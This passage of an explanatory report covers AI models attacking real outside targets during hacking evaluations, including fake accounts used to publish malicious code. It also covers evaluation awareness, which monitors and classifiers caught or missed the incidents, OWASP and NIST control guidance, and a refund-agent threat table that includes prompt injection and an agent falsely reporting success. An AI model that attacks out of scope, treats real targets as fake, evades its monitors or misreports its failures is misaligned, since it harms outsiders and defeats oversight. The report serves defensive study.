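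A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account. GPT-5.5's zero rate is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might have succeeded. By contrast, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

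AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Claude models did better because of improved training or evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic's September assessment suggests that training can reduce biased reasoning. In 12 scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, a grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 had averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning, and its score fell as training continued. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning in a test that the training had not included.

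Faulty training can make such behaviour worse. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 exercises that a model could cheat on, and that version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models in the comparison did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze in April, during which the company flagged more than 10% of its training exercises as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic believes this work helped the newer models, but it did not find a definitive cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

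In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so the newer models' lower attack rates might disappear when they take the situation to be ordinary work. AISI doesn't claim to have shown this, but says it can't confidently credit the improvement to training.

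Models' recognition of tests has continued to rise. In a November post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares figures from Anthropic's own audits, which use the models' internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a choice. The audits found this in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

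That evidence is missing. Both explanations predict that newer models will do better in simulations, so lower rates there don't show which is right. An experiment like the one that edited o3's chain of thought would come closer to showing that. Anthropic's training results are still the stronger positive evidence, because Anthropic deliberately changed the training and then measured the effect. But it measured that effect in simulations too, and the same training could have made the models better at recognising them.

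Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks a test is judging its character has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks only that its targets are fake may see no harm in attacking them. In Anthropic's hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal working traffic.

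### Which safeguards would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. None of these safeguards had been active in the original tests.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 and PyPI | Opus 4.7 and the wrong company | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for tests | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Caught | Caught | Caught |
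| Claude Code's auto mode | Caught (66% of actions blocked) | Caught (55%) | Mostly missed (7%) |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50%) | Caught, but only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The first row is the least surprising, because Anthropic built the live monitor after the incidents, with this kind of behaviour in mind. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen.

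The cyber classifiers caught every incident here, partly because they fired on the instructions, before the model had done anything. They would therefore block someone trying to use Fable 5 for such an attack, but testers would have to turn them off to run the test. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of its turns in each incident.

Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three. In replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's blocks, but only with fairly simple variations, which were blocked too. Auto mode did badly on the research model, possibly because its instructions allow hacking exercises and the attack looked like one.

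The transcript monitor missed the worst of the three because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes, even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

### Changes to testing

AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its hacking tests, and staff must now justify access for each test. It is building controls that limit which outside addresses an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. iTnews reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

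Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them after setting new rules for the organisations that run the tests. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model, with the access keys stored outside the environment. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, and have the model try to break out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

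Under the rules, testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if somebody has left a connection open. If testers instead write "You do not have internet access", a model that finds an open connection may conclude that the internet it sees must be fake. AISI's replays support this advice, since an order not to attack worked far better than 16 facts about the target.

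Live monitoring has to cover the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and the monitor must be given the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's own monitor blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks to add a similar monitor, modified so that the model would not learn to evade it.

A tester can remove the danger to outsiders by simulating the whole internet, as UK AISI did when it tested Astra before release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But models can detect the simulation. In AISI's later tests, Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Full simulation, though the safest way to test a very capable model, may therefore reveal the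 least about how it would act on the real internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. When AISI published its own findings in October, it was still supplying METR with transcripts. An outside review is useful because AISI designed the test that went wrong and Anthropic trained the model, so each has some interest in who is blamed.

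## The OWASP lists and NIST overlays: how organisations choose and combine controls

AISI and Anthropic changed their testing rules after something went wrong. An organisation that wants to choose its controls beforehand can start from published guidance, which groups threats and recommends measures for each group.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks for software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) published the third edition on August 3.

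| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaching an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Too many functions, permissions or unsupervised actions |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or platforms |
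| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Runaway cost, overload and model copying |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or software act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and similar text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attacks on the search that selects text for the model |
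| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software using a model's output without checking it |

The list has no legal force, but Respan, which sells testing tools, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline.

The ranking is a poor guide to which control to build first. EchoLeak began with an injection (ranked 1st) and ended in disclosure (2nd), but the data got out through an automatically loaded image. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that route now falls under improper output handling, which ranks last. A team that built controls in ranked order would therefore leave one of the most effective defences against EchoLeak until last.

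### A vote and 7,714 incidents

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. Two of the project's leaders explain the method in an unofficial analysis, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026).

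A vote by about 29 people largely determines the list's order, although OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing it. The voters scored 20 candidate risks: the ten from 2025, six new ones, and four narrower risks that count towards a broader entry.

The incident collection has 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Three public databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of those, and AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies, supplied the other 342. Three language models sorted these records into categories and classified 2,394 of them, more than a third, as describing no weakness in a language model. Typical examples involve biased hiring tools and surveillance drones. According to a later passage, the classifier behind the ranking put every incident into some category, so it is unclear how far these records affected the ranking.

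The vote and the incidents agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Lambros and Wilson still call the expert ranking robust, because none of the four language models they tested sorted incidents more accurately than the classifier behind the ranking. That test checks only the choice of classifier, so it can't show whether the databases are missing important incidents.

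### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Voters put prompt injection first. It ranked 12th of the 20 candidates by incidents alone, which would have left it off the list. OWASP, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says teams fight injection so hard that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti takes the low count to mean that "the defenses are working".

The count can't show that. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and defences stop 99% of them, 100 attacks succeed. The same number succeed if attackers make 1,000 attempts and defences stop 90%. If one in ten successful attacks becomes public, the databases gain ten records in either case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate catalogue of agent failures, warns that its own counts can't measure how well controls work, partly because people seldom report controls that worked.

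Good defence may explain part of the difference, because newer models resist injection better. But it should also have reduced the count for sensitive information disclosure, since companies have fought data leaks for decades, and disclosure ranks near the top of both the vote and the incident record. Poireault also reports that Fogel, the OWASP contributor, was still calling injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

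Under-reporting is at least as plausible an explanation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Under-reporting would explain the ranking only if it affected prompt injection more than other risks, which it probably does. A deepfake works only if people see it, whereas EchoLeak's victim would have noticed a broken image at most. A company that finds an injection in its in-house agent also has little reason to enter it in a catalogue of flaws in other people's software.

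Misclassification could hide more prompt injection cases. The classifier was right about 93% of the records it filed under prompt injection, but only 31% of those it filed under hidden context exposure, a category that Lambros and Wilson say gets confused with injection. Many incidents involve both, and each record gets only one label. EchoLeak, for example, could reasonably go under injection, disclosure or output handling. A statistical correction for known errors can't determine which of several correct labels to count.

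The 12th place is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th, so the records are compatible with a place in the top five. Researchers can't tell from these records which explanation is right without knowing how many attacks organisations faced and how many they blocked. The possible consequences of injection in systems such as Copilot support its high rank better than OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents does.

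### The opposite gap for misinformation

Misinformation ranked second by incidents but 13th in the vote. OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate it, arguing that a wrong answer now often leads to a wrong action when software or another agent relies on it. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a deleted database could not be restored.

However, Lambros and Wilson attribute the high count mainly to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, rather than to people relying on faulty answers. In these incidents, a model may do exactly what its user wants. A fake video of a politician, for example, could count as misinformation, as weaponised use of AI or as a bypass of a safety filter, and human reviewers also had trouble separating these categories.

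The classifier assigned 863 incidents to weaponised use, although only 342 records in the whole dataset came from AIAAIC. At least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws, where reports of deepfakes would be out of place. For most categories, the statistical model also assumes that the classifier finds only about 1% of the relevant AIAAIC reports, so each report it finds can count as dozens. These incident data are weak evidence for ranking misinformation higher, although it may deserve a higher place.

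### Least agency

Excessive agency rose three places to third, and OWASP's leaders consider it a risk for which the votes match the incidents. Its three causes are unneeded functions, unneeded permissions, and freedom to act without anyone checking. Least privilege addresses the first two. For example, an agent that sorts refund requests for a clerk doesn't need to be able to pay them. "Least agency" extends the principle to the third by giving an agent no more independence than its task requires.

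The LLM list treats a model as one component of an application. On December 10, 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers agents that use tools and keep memories. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it. The agentic list highlights hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. Many incidents fall under both lists, and OWASP advises reading them together.

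Larry Maccherone, a software company founder quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that restricting agents will stop them finding and repairing their own security gaps. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when it generates new behaviour on every run, so organisations should invest in detecting failures quickly. Detection is necessary, but organisations can also limit an agent's actions without predicting its behaviour. For example, a payment system can refuse all refunds above £50, regardless of why the agent requests them.

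### The Agent Control Standard

Developers working from a list of risks must each decide where to put the checks. The Agent Control Standard is meant to make those places the same across agent products. Version 0.1.0 appeared on May 27, 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the standard had joined its project.

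The standard has three layers. The first is a set of hooks, where the agent's software pauses and requests a decision from a separate program called the guardian. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* gives receiving input, calling an outside tool and running code as examples of hooks. According to NHIMG, the guardian can permit, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask someone about it. If an agent tries to refund £80 on a £50 order, the guardian could block the payment, reduce it to £50 or send it to a clerk.

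The second layer records each step in formats that existing monitoring tools can read. The third, the agent bill of materials, is an inventory of the agent's models, tools, knowledge sources, memory stores and connections to other agents. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* also recommends recording each component's author and current version. When researchers expose a malicious skill, as Koi did on ClawHub, a company with a current inventory can quickly identify which of its agents use the skill.

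The Agent Control Standard covers where a check happens, but the organisation still has to write a good policy. If the guardian is a language model, it can also miss dangerous actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. The project is at an early stage. According to its roadmap, a sample guardian and support for denying and modifying actions in MCP will come in later versions. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is separate, though it has the same initials.

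### NIST's overlays

Organisations that already follow a general security catalogue may prefer to adapt it. One such catalogue is NIST's SP 800-53, which lists security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a way to customise SP 800-53 for one technology or setting. An overlay selects controls, modifies them, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, SP 800-53 includes a limit on failed logins, but each organisation chooses the number. An overlay for agents could similarly set the number of blocked tool calls after which an agent should be suspended.

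NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- generative assistants built on language models
- predictive systems, such as those that screen CVs or assess credit
- single agents
- groups of agents
- the work of AI developers

NIST has published much less so far. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems in January 2026. As of October 20, 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no finished overlay and no draft for assistants or agents. Organisations can apply the underlying catalogue now, but they have to adapt it themselves.

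The page got its current title that day. The project had been called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, but an executive order of September 29 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name. The planned overlays still cover the same five uses, including CV screening.

### What the law adds

OWASP's lists are voluntary, but some related duties are required by law. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The rest of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. Constantin (2026) points out that the Act governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent.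 It would cover an exploited flaw in an agent's software, but not a retailer's decision to let a working agent pay unlimited refunds.

The EU AI Act regulates some uses as well as products, and it applies in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. For the most capable models, these include adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will also have to withstand attacks like data poisoning. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, though customers generally have to be told they are dealing with an AI system.

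Voluntary guidance can influence legal duties. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide, says it shaped the draft security standard for the AI Act.

### Adoption

There is little good evidence on how many organisations use these controls. People downloaded OWASP's 2026 list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, which shows interest but not whether organisations use it.

The security company IRONSCALES surveyed 501 US IT and cybersecurity professionals in October 2026. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, reports its finding that most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one. The finding doesn't show which controls those companies had adopted. IRONSCALES benefits from alarm about security, and respondents may differ on what counts as an incident. If the result is even roughly right, public databases include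 only a small share of incidents, which makes under-reporting a more likely explanation for some of the gaps in OWASP's data.

### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online marketplace wants an agent to read customers' messages, look up orders and pay refunds. Constantin lists four measures that Wilson recommends, and all of them fit:

- The agent looks up orders with a read-only tool.
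- It works under the identity of the customer in the conversation, so it can't open anyone else's orders.
- Ordinary software checks every refund against the company's rules before paying.
- A person approves refunds above £50.

The table assigns each of the four kinds of threat to someone who can fix it, with a test and a record that an auditor could inspect.

| Threat | Control | Owner | Test | Evidence |
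|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt:** a seller's note tells the agent to send money elsewhere | The refund tool accepts only an order number, and software pays the original card | Payments engineers | Plant instructions in notes and rewrite the ones that fail | Number of attempts and of improper refunds |
| **Inference:** someone runs up the bill, or times a shared cache to guess another customer's prompt | Limits on tokens and tool calls, and a separate cache for each customer | Platform team | Exceed a limit, and compare response times between two test accounts | Cost at cut-off and timing results |
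| **Misuse:** a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived | Delivery records, and a refund allowance shared by linked accounts | Fraud team | Mix false claims with honest ones | False claims paid and honest claims refused |
| **Deception:** the agent reports a successful refund after seeing it fail | The payment system sends the confirmation, and software compares the agent's messages with the accounts | Internal auditors | Make the refund tool fail | Mismatches, with the agent's reasoning if available |

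The refund tool's design is the main defence against injection. The model can't specify a card or an amount, so a malicious note can at worst make it request a refund that the rules already allow.

If the software allows each customer three automatic refunds of up to £50 a month, 1,000 fraudulent accounts can still cost the company £150,000 a month. A daily limit on the total, say £5,000, would stop further payments until somebody had looked at them. If the limit for individual approval is so low that clerks see hundreds of harmless requests a day, they will probably stop reading them, as many of the testers in Anthropic's coding study seem to have done.

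Respan advises matching every OWASP category to a feature of the application before testing. An agent that doesn't use similarity search has nothing to test under vector weaknesses. Supply chain weaknesses do apply, but testers can't check for them by chatting with the agent, because they need access to the systems that build it. The results should mark anything untested as untested, not as a pass. They should also name the edition of the list, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

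Published guidance covers the deception row least. OWASP's LLM list has no entry for a model that deliberately conceals something. Its misinformation entry covers false output whatever the cause, and the controls in its excessive agency entry limit the damage, but neither entry covers how to detect an agent that is hiding its failures. The agentic list comes closer, since one contributor's comment on it mentions "rogue autonomous behaviors". NIST's planned overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

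The marketplace can detect that a message doesn't match its accounts, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or lied. The marketplace also can't retrain a commercial model and may not see the model's full reasoning. For evidence about deception, it depends largely on the developer's tests, such as those that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.
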